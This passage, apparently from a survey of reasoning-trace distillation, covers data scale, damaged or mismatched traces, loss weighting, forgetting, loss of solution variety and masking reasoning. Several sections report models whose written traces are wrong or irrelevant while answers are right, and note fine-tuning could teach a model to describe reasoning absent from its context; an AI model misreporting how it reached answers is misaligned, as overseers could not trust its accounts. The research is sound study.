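More data still helps. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a distillation dataset, then scaled up the best recipe to 1.2 million traces. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these traces scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the target benchmarks. They also tried several ways of removing traces with wrong answers, but none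 brought a significant gain. Such filtering seems to matter less in distillation than when a model trains on its own traces, presumably because a strong teacher's failed attempt still contains a lot of sound reasoning.

A stronger teacher may sometimes add nothing. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, report that on a financial reasoning task, a model trained on its own output scored the same as one trained on a more advanced model's output. This suggests that a gain after distillation needn't come from the teacher's superior ability, but the result covers only one task and comes from CTGT, a company with its own finance models to promote.

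### What the reasoning adds to the answers

Measuring the value of the reasoning text requires removing it while keeping the teacher and the problems fixed. Li and colleagues did this with 4,618 correct QwQ traces in mathematics. Each trace had a long exploratory part, followed by a final solution with a step-by-step explanation. The student trained on complete traces averaged 66.3% on four mathematics benchmarks. The student trained on only the final solutions averaged 49.5%, below the 56.7% the model scored before this training.

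The exploratory text added about 17 points, and training without it made the model worse. The solutions still explained their steps, so this isn't quite a comparison with training on answers alone.

A second comparison in the same paper used short worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems. Training on these lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%. On AIME, the student averaged 687 tokens per problem after this training, compared with 825 before it and 15,902 for the student trained on QwQ's traces. The short solutions came from a different source, so their quality may explain part of the drop.

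Li and colleagues reproduce a short solution that reaches a wrong answer despite noting a contradiction. The problem is to count the whole numbers n for which a certain square root containing a fraction is real. The solution wrongly assumes that the fraction's denominator must be positive, and it derives two incompatible conditions, that n is above 1,000 and that n is at most 100. It notes the contradiction, disregards the first condition and answers 100. The correct answer is 901. A long trace would have had room to go back and find the mistaken assumption.

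OpenAI ran a narrower test of what a student gains from the exact reasoning when it can already see nearly everything else. It described the test on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a document about rivals who copy its models. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same pretrained model. One trained on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces.

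Both students then went through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. OpenAI tested them before and after this round on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. The scores below are for the largest budget tested, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count, and come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

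| Benchmark | Stage | Student given summaries | Student given exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on exact traces gave a clear advantage over training on summaries in all four comparisons, but reinforcement learning had a larger effect. It raised the summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points, more than twice the exact-trace student's lead before reinforcement learning. On both benchmarks, the summary student scored higher after reinforcement learning than the exact-trace student did before it.

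The order could reverse when the students had fewer tokens to reason with. At a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning and the exact-trace student scored 13.6%. News reports differ on how general this reversal was. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the exact-trace student stayed ahead only at the largest budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is less specific, reporting an advantage at "higher inference budgets". A plausible explanation is that the exact-trace student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished, while the summary student had learned to reason more compactly.

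The study doesn't show how much reasoning text adds to answers alone, because the comparison data also included tool calls and summaries, which reveal a good deal about how the teacher approached a task. The gap of 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning is therefore the benefit of having the exact wording as well. The gap over answers alone could well be larger. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning from rivals, and the result supports that policy, so independent replication would be useful. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training procedures.

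Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that when reinforcement learning follows distillation, approximate traces can improve a model as much as the full hidden traces. OpenAI's scores at its largest budget don't support this, although its summaries may have been less informative than those approximations. Both studies suggest that testing a model right after fine-tuning is a poor way to predict how much the exact text will matter in the finished model.

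### Damaged traces

Damaging the features of reasoning traces one at a time can show which ones help the student. Li and colleagues made many altered versions of their set of 4,618 QwQ traces and trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on each version. In some, they changed the content of the steps but kept their order. In others, they deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, while leaving the final solution intact.

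| Training data | Average on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Only traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" or "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled (33%, 67%, all) | 62.3%, 57.2%, 56.1% |
| Steps deleted (33%, 67%, all) | 62.3%, 53.5%, 49.5% |
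| Steps replaced (33%, 67%, all) | 63.7%, 52.0%, 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Heavy structural damage wiped out the entire gain from training, while most changes to content lowered scores by only three or four points. Students trained on shuffled traces opened more than 92% of their responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and referred to earlier calculations they had never made. Students trained on traces with replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" without a Case 1.

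The claim about content is too strong, though, because randomizing all the digits destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The model could probably tolerate 70% because the correct digit was still the most common one. A randomly chosen digit is right a tenth of the time, so at 70% the correct digit appears in about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of cases, and each wrong digit in about 7%. Over thousands of examples the random errors largely cancel out, so the students could still learn correct content even though most of the digits were wrong. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the data contains no information about which is correct.

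Similarly, traces with wrong answers are a milder test than they sound, because a long attempt by a strong model can contain hundreds of correct steps and a single error that makes the answer wrong.

The differences between the milder changes are also too small to interpret. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Training on wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and 2.5 of those come from three AIME problems. Altering a third of the steps, by any of the three methods, reduced accuracy about as much as removing every "wait". The evidence for a structural effect is convincing only when most of the steps are out of place, where scores fall on the larger benchmarks as well as on AIME. Shuffling all the steps, for instance, lowered the score on MATH-500 from 89.2% to 81.8%.

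Random errors may be less harmful than consistent ones, because a rule that is wrong in the same way in every trace doesn't average out. This could explain why practitioners sometimes find careful checking worthwhile when *OpenThoughts* did not. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which more than 5,000 people fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model to work out hidden rules in puzzles. The strongest entries used programs to solve the puzzles and write the traces, then checked the traces and repaired or discarded faulty ones. NVIDIA rates this approach well above training on prompts and final answers, but warns that a convincing trace can still teach the wrong shortcut. The entries also differed in many other ways, so their ranking can't isolate the effect of checking.

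### Traces that belong to another problem

Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The problems were mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, which the standard search algorithm A* can solve. The algorithm keeps a list of cells it could visit next, repeatedly picks the most promising one, and stops when it reaches the goal. A log of these choices served as the reasoning text, and the path through the maze was the answer. Because the algorithm's rules are exact, a program could check every step of a trace as well as the path.

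One study trained small transformers from scratch on mazes, with no pretraining on ordinary language. One model learned from mazes paired with their own search logs and correct paths. Another learned from mazes paired with their correct paths but with logs from different mazes. On new mazes of the kind used in training, both models found a valid path about half the time, well above a model trained on paths alone. On one unfamiliar type of maze, the model trained on mismatched logs solved about 26%, while the model trained on correct logs solved under 3%. Even the model trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a valid path.

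The mismatched logs couldn't have taught the model how to search the maze in front of it. Something else about them must have helped.

### A procedure or more room to compute

One interpretation of the experiments with language models is that traces teach a procedure of trying an approach, checking it, and backing out if it fails. This would explain why the order of the steps matters, since each step responds to earlier ones, and why isolated errors, which don't obscure the procedure, do little harm. It would also explain why a few thousand examples are enough for a pretrained student, which has already learned the mathematics and needs only to learn a way of applying it. But it can't explain the maze experiments, where training on a log for the wrong maze worked as well as training on a log for the right one.

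The other reading is that a trace mostly gives the model more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers, along with a format that makes it use them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) provides some support for this. Small transformers trained to write meaningless dots before the answer solved two artificial tasks that they couldn't solve by answering directly. They learned to use the dots only with specially designed training data, which may be why the dots in Wei and colleagues' prompts didn't help.

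However, extra computation and the format of the reasoning alone don't explain Li and colleagues' results. Students trained on traces with shuffled steps wrote longer responses than the student trained on traces in the right order, but did no better than the original model. A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as many tokens as the original model and used 45 times as many words like "wait", but its average score was slightly lower.

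The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. The maze experiments paired mazes with complete, orderly search logs from other mazes, whereas Li and colleagues shuffled the steps within traces and so made them incoherent. Both results would follow if a student needs coherent traces but doesn't always need them to match the problem. The missing experiment is to train a pretrained model on mathematics problems that are each paired with an intact trace for a different problem. Li and colleagues came close when they replaced every step, but they drew the replacements at random, which also made the traces incoherent.

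The maze result may not carry over to pretrained models solving AIME problems. A pretrained model has learned that later text usually depends on earlier text, so irrelevant reasoning is likely to distort its answer. A model trained from scratch has not learned this pattern and can learn to ignore the log. The two tasks also require different kinds of answers. A path through a maze is a long series of moves, and the model reads each move it has written before choosing the next, so it can work step by step while writing the answer. The answer to an AIME problem is a single number, so any written intermediate steps have to appear in the reasoning text.

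The maze experiments show that a trace can raise accuracy without describing how the model reached its answer, so an accuracy gain does not prove that the student follows the reasoning it writes. For pretrained students solving mathematics problems, though, the damage from shuffling the steps is hard to explain unless later steps depend partly on earlier ones.

### Long traces and small students

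A student benefits from being shown a procedure only if it can carry out the steps. Li and colleagues trained eight models on the same 17,000 R1 traces, and seven improved noticeably, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B gained little on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Before the training, it had solved fewer than 10% of them even when given eight attempts at each and credited if any was correct. Across the students tested, training on the traces helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts scored the same way. A student's gain from a small set of traces therefore seems to depend on how many problems it can already solve in several attempts, much as its gain from reinforcement learning does.

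*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared training students on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with training them on short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. Students with up to 3 billion parameters often did better with the short solutions, while larger students tended to do better with the long traces. Small students also tended to learn more from a smaller teacher than from a large one.

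Longer traces give a student more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. If it made one every 10,000 tokens on average, it would get through a 700-token solution without one about 93% of the time, but through a 16,000-token trace only about 20% of the time. A capable student makes up for this by catching its own mistakes, which is much of what the extra tokens are for. A weak student may learn to write the checks without being able to spot the errors, in which case the extra length adds chances to go wrong without helping it recover.

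A 3-billion-parameter student trained on about one long reasoning trace for every four short solutions scored more than 8 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks than when trained on long traces alone. Replacing part of the large teacher's data with data from a smaller one had a similar effect. The short examples keep most of the training close to what the student can already do, which lowers the KL term in the loss, while the long ones still expose the student to checking and backtracking.

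However, DeepSeek's smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, reached 28.9% on AIME, more than double the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o on the same exam. The experiments on small students used a few thousand problems, whereas DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples and started from a version of Qwen already specialized in mathematics. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama student also did far better than Li and colleagues' results with 17,000 traces would suggest. So the advice to give small students short traces is best supported for small datasets and general-purpose models, and long traces can work even for a very small student if there is enough data.

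Shortening the traces is another option, but the method matters. When Li and colleagues deleted a third of the steps at random, the student's average fell by 4 points. When they deleted two-thirds, it fell by almost 13, more than the whole gain from training. Competitors in NVIDIA's contest compressed their traces by cutting repeated scaffolding and wordy representations of simple data. The contest had a fixed token budget, so a model with the right logic could still fail by running out of tokens before it gave an answer. OpenAI's exact-trace student may have had the same problem at 16,000 tokens. If so, the best length for a training trace depends partly on how many tokens the student can write in use.

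## How training unfolds: token weight, order of stages and loss of variety

The length of a trace also affects what a student learns from it, because fine-tuning normally gives every token the same weight. In a trace with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, the reasoning makes up 98.8% of the tokens in the loss and the answer only 1.2%, although benchmarks usually grade only the answer.

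### Where the training signal goes

Suppose the loss averages 0.5 per token in both the reasoning and the answer of that trace. If the student learned to write the answer perfectly, its average loss would fall only from 0.5 to 0.494. Getting about 1% better at predicting the reasoning would lower it by the same amount. Fine-tuning on long traces therefore mostly trains the student to write reasoning, and a falling loss is a poor guide to whether its answers are improving.

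Weighting all tokens equally makes sense because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so equal weights train the student to match the teacher's whole responses. *VCORE* (2025) calls equal weighting a natural default, but objects that the student can learn much more from some tokens than from others, and that a mistaken token in a trace counts as much as a correct one.

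Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the training signal. If the student gives the next token in the trace probability p, the loss gradient on that token's score is p − 1. A token with probability 0.2 therefore has a gradient 80 times as large as one with probability 0.99. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a minority of high-loss tokens provides most of the signal. These tend to be words that change the direction of the reasoning, while routine calculations such as 3 + 2 = 5 have low loss. The final answer often repeats the last line of the reasoning, so its share of the signal may be even lower than 1.2%. In that case the imbalance does little harm, because the student has little left to learn about the answer.

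A token can also be hard to predict without affecting the result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a token's importance by replacing it and checking whether the answer is still correct. For example, the answer stays correct when "determine" replaces "calculate", but not when "break" replaces "consider". The method then fine-tunes only on tokens whose replacement makes the answer wrong.

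A simpler remedy is to average the loss separately over the two parts of the response:

L = (1 − λ) × mean reasoning loss + λ × mean answer loss

With λ = 0.5, each answer token in the example counts 80 times as much as a reasoning token. Setting λ to 0.012 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 1 masks the reasoning. Ghita and Desai (2026) used λ = 0.5 in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* because an earlier study of theirs found that balancing the reasoning and the answer gave better results than the ordinary average.

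In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. They cite a dataset in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer. They gave the reasoning and the answer equal weight at first, then halved the weight on the reasoning during training. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.2 to 2.4 points in all six comparisons (three models on two benchmarks). The largest gain came from a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on science questions. The share of its responses that never reached an answer also fell, from 4.8% to 2.8%, so much of that gain may come from finishing more often rather than reasoning better.

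### When the answer is right before the trace is

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tracked how models learn during training. They trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as people's heights, which let them check every step of a trace. The models learned the individual facts about all the entities but saw questions that combined facts for only 90% of them. The test used the other 10%, so the models could not rely on memorized answers.

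Some models learned to answer directly, and others learned to write out the relevant facts first. After 200,000 training steps, all of them answered questions about the familiar entities perfectly, but their accuracy on the held-out entities differed widely.

| Task | Trained on answers only | Trained on traces and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
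| Sort four | 4% | 83% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Traces helped most on tasks that need several dependent steps. They failed on the last task because, although the models listed the candidates for each condition correctly 93% of the time, finding the entity common to both lists was still too hard. A trace seems to help only if the model can learn the steps that remain.

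Accuracy on the held-out entities stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly, a pattern known as grokking. Pengmei and colleagues fitted it with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of training steps t:

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−s (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

L is the highest accuracy the model approaches, t₀ is the step at which it gets halfway there, and s is the steepness of the curve. For sorting three entities, the fitted values give about 5% accuracy after 20,000 steps, 45% after 55,000 and 88% after 200,000. For five entities, the halfway point rose to 118,000 steps. On chains of relations, the models trained on traces generalized within 3,000 steps, while those trained on answers alone never did. Pengmei and colleagues compare traces to a chemical catalyst, which replaces one high barrier with several lower ones. The curves are consistent with this analogy, but an S-shaped curve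 with three adjustable values would also be consistent with many other explanations.

Partway through training, the models often wrote a wrong trace and then a correct answer. To measure this, Pengmei and colleagues define an "unfaithfulness gap":

gap = P(answer correct) − P(answer and trace both correct)

The gap is the percentage of answers that are correct minus the percentage of responses that are correct throughout. For example, if these are 60% and 45%, the gap is 15 points. It was near zero early in training, when the models could produce neither correct answers nor fully correct responses, then widened, and closed as training continued. Harder versions of a task had a larger gap that took longer to close. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models find shortcuts to the answer before they learn to follow the steps.

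However, a model can also follow a wrong trace to a correct answer. Suppose Alice is 65 inches tall, Bob 72 and Chloe 68, and the model writes 66 for Alice. Bob is still the tallest, so the gap counts this response as unfaithful even if the model compared the heights it had written. For sorting, the gap is also inflated because the answer score gives partial credit and the combined score doesn't. The gap is therefore a more reliable measure of how often traces are invalid than of how often the model ignores them. It still matters for training data, because a developer who sampled traces from such a half-trained model and checked only the answers would keep invalid traces that ended in correct answers.

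### On-policy and off-policy traces

Training on another model's text usually moves a student further from its starting point than training on its own text does. A student that gives a word a probability of 1% will write it about once in every 100 opportunities. A teacher may write the same word nearly every time, and each occurrence produces a large gradient in the student.

One can calculate how far filtering a model's own samples would move it. Let π be the model's distribution over traces for a problem and J its pass rate. Keeping only the correct traces gives a new distribution q, in which each of them is 1/J times as likely as before. The divergence is then

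KL(q ‖ π) = Σ_z q(z) log(q(z)/π(z)) = log(1/J)

For a pass rate of 30%, this divergence is 1.2 for the whole trace, whatever its length. If a teacher's text diverges from the student's by an average of only 0.1 per token, the total over 4,000 tokens is 400. Much of that could come from differences in style that don't affect whether the answer is right. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, by this measure, no distribution containing only correct answers is closer to the original model than q.

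They also found that the further training moves a model from the original, the more it tends to forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the model's other abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of them. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a much simpler image-classification experiment.

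The source of the training text seems to affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own current correct samples, with no penalty for wrong ones, it forgot about as little as with GRPO. Fine-tuning a model on text from another model trained with reinforcement learning also gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So off-policy text need not cause much forgetting if it is close to what the student would write.

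Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, report larger losses. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the results with those from GRPO. The table shows the change in accuracy on the new task and then the average change on other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number.

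| Model | New task | Fine-tuning on the larger model's text | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues found that training on the model's own correct responses didn't prevent forgetting when all the responses were collected before training began, since such text gradually stops being on-policy as the model changes. Collecting new responses at the start of each pass through the data avoided most of the forgetting and took less computation than sampling at every step. They also found cases in which KL divergence did not predict forgetting, so it is probably a useful indicator but not one that always holds. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026)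 keeps the ordinary fine-tuning loss but first uses sampling to bring off-policy data closer to what the model would write.

On-policy distillation is meant to keep the advantages of both sources. The student writes the trace and the teacher scores every token, usually through KL(π_S ‖ π_T), the reverse of the divergence that ordinary distillation minimizes. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calls this signal dense because a 4,000-token trace receives 4,000 scores, where reinforcement learning would give it one reward. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported that its small Qwen3 models did better with this method than with reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the computing time. NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

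However, a controlled comparison casts doubt on how much of the benefit comes from the student writing the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) separately varied the source of the traces, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each update). On-policy distillation had no consistent advantage in final accuracy or forgetting. The learning rate determined how much the student forgot. But on-policy text consistently helped students generalize to harder versions of Countdown.

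Learning rate could explain some of what Chen and colleagues saw, since lowering it also reduced forgetting in their experiments, although the model then learned less of the new task. It is less likely to explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because they compared the best trade-offs from dozens of training settings. A better explanation may be that their methods had different targets. Reinforcement learning can converge on any correct solution, including one close to the original model, while distillation pulls the student towards the teacher whichever of them writes the text.

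On-policy text can also make a reasoning model worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained models using copies of themselves as teachers, and gave the teachers extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Across five reasoning models, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by as much as 17% in relative terms. Perhaps a teacher that has the solution gives low scores to the exploration and checking that a student without it still needs.

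Dense scores from a larger teacher don't guarantee a gain either. Ghita and Desai trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match a 4-billion-parameter one on 536,000 existing traces. All the resulting students scored lower than before training on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ghita and Desai attribute the drop to drift caused by the training texts. The student model had already been trained extensively, so it had more to lose than a base model would.

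### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A model can keep its other abilities and still lose variety in how it solves problems. Suppose it uses method A half the time, with a 90% success rate, and method B half the time, with a 60% success rate. If each round of training makes the model reproduce exactly the mix of methods in its correct traces, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. A's share is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Reinforcement learning also favors A, because A has a higher average reward.

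Entropy measures this narrowing:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability of method i. In the example, H starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.52 bits after five rounds and 0.12 after ten. Researchers usually compute entropy over the next token instead, which is easier to measure but can be misleading. A model that alternates between "calculate" and "determine" has higher token entropy without having another way to solve the problem.

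Average accuracy on these problems rises from 75% to 89%, but the narrowing can hurt on harder problems. Suppose that only B works on some harder problem, and only one time in five. The original model solves that problem in 10% of its attempts, so it almost certainly finds a solution within 64 attempts. After ten rounds, it tries B so rarely that 64 attempts produce a solution only about 20% of the time. This is one way training could lower pass@k at large k, as it sometimes did in Limit-of-RLVR. The loss matters most where a program can pick out the correct attempt. It also leaves GRPO with more groups in which every sample fails, which slows later training.

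When two methods have equal success rates, one can still replace the other by chance. If one produces fewer correct traces in a round, the model will use it less often in the next, and training can't reward a method that no longer appears in the samples. This loss is more likely when the developer samples only a few traces per problem.

In distillation, the direction of the KL divergence affects how varied the student's solutions are. Ordinary distillation pushes a student to cover all the solutions the teacher writes. The reverse divergence penalizes text the teacher would be unlikely to write, so a student can score well by writing only one of the teacher's solutions. Consistent with this, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* found that the ordinary direction gave larger gains in pass@k on the task used for training.

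Chen and colleagues credit the reverse divergence with reducing forgetting. In their simple model, old knowledge and the new task are two separate peaks of probability. Training with the reverse divergence moved the new peak and left the old one almost intact, while training with the ordinary direction took some probability away from the old peak. The reverse divergence's tendency to concentrate probability can thus protect old skills but also reduce the variety of solutions to the new task.

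### Why traces get longer

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers encourages this, because the reward doesn't penalise length. If an extra check adds 1,000 tokens and raises the pass rate from 60% to 61%, training will still reinforce it.

The original version of GRPO may add to the growth in length because it penalizes long wrong responses less per token. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a wrong response of 8,000 tokens receives one-eighth of the penalty it would in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning lengthens traces more directly, since students copy the length of their teacher's text.

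Models can also easily fail to learn when to stop reasoning. In many reasoning models, a single marker separates the reasoning from the answer, so it is only one of the 4,050 tokens in the earlier example. Perek and colleagues grouped this marker with the answer to give it more weight. To save computation, Ghita and Desai trained students on only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. With 13 or 26 tokens per position, a Nemotron student never learned to write the closing marker, and they couldn't score the student on the benchmarks.

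Some of the added length is unnecessary. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to write shorter traces by fine-tuning it on fresh samples from its current version, and accuracy held up. A version trained on fixed batches of samples shortened its traces less and lost substantial accuracy. *CRISP* (2026) trains a model to write as it would if told to be concise. It argues that this causes little forgetting on hard problems, because most steps in those problems are essential and the instruction changes little.

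### The order of the stages

Earlier fine-tuning determines which solutions are available to reinforcement learning. Perek and colleagues tested this by applying the same reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning and after their reweighted version. Models that started from the reweighted version finished 0.7 to 3.5 points higher. For a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answering questions about diagrams, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning but raised it from 65.8% to 67.8% after the reweighted version.

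The model that scores higher before reinforcement learning is not always the better starting point, because a cold start that teaches one style of solution very well may leave too little variety for reinforcement learning to select from. A cold start on long traces also makes every later sample take more compute to generate.

Developers can also introduce reasoning text much earlier. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, including mathematics and code. For the others, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the data. Depending on the model, these came from a large, varied collection, from the 1.2 million long traces of *OpenThoughts*, or from both. All four were then fine-tuned on reasoning data. The two columns of scores use different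 tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 34.0 (with twice the fine-tuning data) |
| *OpenThoughts* traces | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The model without reasoning data in pretraining didn't catch up even with twice as much fine-tuning data. Akter and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a version of that model fine-tuned on the usual amount of data, and to the model pretrained on both collections. The model pretrained on both collections averaged 56.7%, compared with 37.9% for the other, and scored 45.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3%. DeepSeek had suggested that reasoning traces in R1's pretraining data helped its later reinforcement learning, and this experiment makes that more plausible.

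It doesn't show that such data works better early than late, because pretraining included 200 billion tokens of it (20% of a trillion), and doubling the fine-tuning set probably added far less. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because the large collection contained simple questions and answers as well as detailed reasoning, and over half of it was mathematics. A fairer test would be to pretrain another model on the same questions and answers with the reasoning removed. The weak result for *OpenThoughts* is also hard to interpret, because the model must have seen the same traces many times. Without repetition, each example would have to supply about 167,000 tokens to reach 200 billion.

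Akter and colleagues found the opposite ranking in fine-tuning. Models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 45.0% after fine-tuning on *OpenThoughts*, compared with 31.5% after fine-tuning on the large collection. The long traces in *OpenThoughts* improved reasoning but weakened instruction following, where scores were 11 points lower.

### Several generations of traces

Models pretrained on existing traces also learn from older models, which may themselves have learned from others. Perek and colleagues used data that other researchers had made by having one model describe images in words and DeepSeek-R1 reason about the descriptions. There is little direct evidence on what happens to reasoning text over many such generations.

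Short chains of training on model-generated text can work well. In Chen and colleagues' refreshed fine-tuning, each round trains on text from the previous round's model. This matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues transferred the results of reinforcement learning to another model without worsening the trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. But both experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and neither tested a long series of separately trained models.

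Checking the answers in every generation limits the buildup of wrong answers, but it doesn't bring back methods that earlier models stopped using or remove invalid steps that happen to end in a correct answer. Traces from unrelated models could restore some of the variety, as pooling did for Yuan and colleagues, but the benefit would be smaller if the pooled models had all learned from the same teacher.

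## What happens when the reasoning is left out

A developer who doesn't want a new model to pick up an earlier model's reasoning habits can leave reasoning text out of the training examples. The new model still learns from those examples, and what it learns depends on how the developer leaves the text out.

A formula from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) makes the options easier to compare. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer, a model that writes its steps first gives the whole trace the probability

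P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Fine-tuning on full traces raises both the probability of the reasoning given the prompt, P(r | x), and the probability of the answer given the prompt and the reasoning, P(y | x, r). Masking the reasoning keeps it in the context but excludes it from the loss, so training raises only P(y | x, r). Deleting the reasoning from the training data instead raises P(y | x), which trains the model to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

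### Four ways to leave it out

| Method | What the model sees first | What it learns to write | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the reasoning | The question | The answer | All the steps |
| Masking the reasoning | The question and the reasoning | The answer | Practice in writing steps |
| Replacing it with a summary | The question | The summary, then the answer | False starts, checks and most intermediate results |
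| Dropping the reasoning of earlier turns | Earlier questions and answers, then the new question | The new reasoning and answer | Earlier work that never reached an answer |

Masking can leave a model very little to learn. In the cafeteria trace, the number 9 appears twice before the answer, so a model given those lines might assign the final 9 a probability of 0.99, for a penalty of only 0.01. The example mostly teaches the model to copy the conclusion of the reasoning. That has some value, since written steps are more informative when the answer follows from them. But the model also learns to rely on reasoning that was nearly always right in training, and in use it has to generate that reasoning itself.

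Masking is more useful when it covers only part of a trace. A developer can mask a mistaken step and train on the correction that follows, so that the model learns to recover from the error without learning to make it. When training agents (models that act through software tools), developers usually mask the tools' output, which the model must read but never has to write. They also have to decide whether to mask the marker that ends the reasoning, because masking it removes the training on when to stop.

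Dropping the reasoning of earlier turns mainly saves space. Suppose each turn of a conversation has a 50-token question, 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. By the tenth turn, the earlier text takes up 36,900 tokens with the reasoning and 900 without it. If the software deletes old reasoning when the model is in use, the training examples should leave it out too, or the model will learn to rely on text that won't be there. The developer then needs a separate example for each turn, because the first turn's reasoning has to be included when the model learns to write that turn, but removed when it learns to write the second.

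In the cafeteria trace, the model checked its sum a second way. If that reasoning is left out of the conversation and the user asks about the check in the next turn, the model can only guess. Fine-tuning on such conversations could teach it to describe reasoning that isn't in its context.

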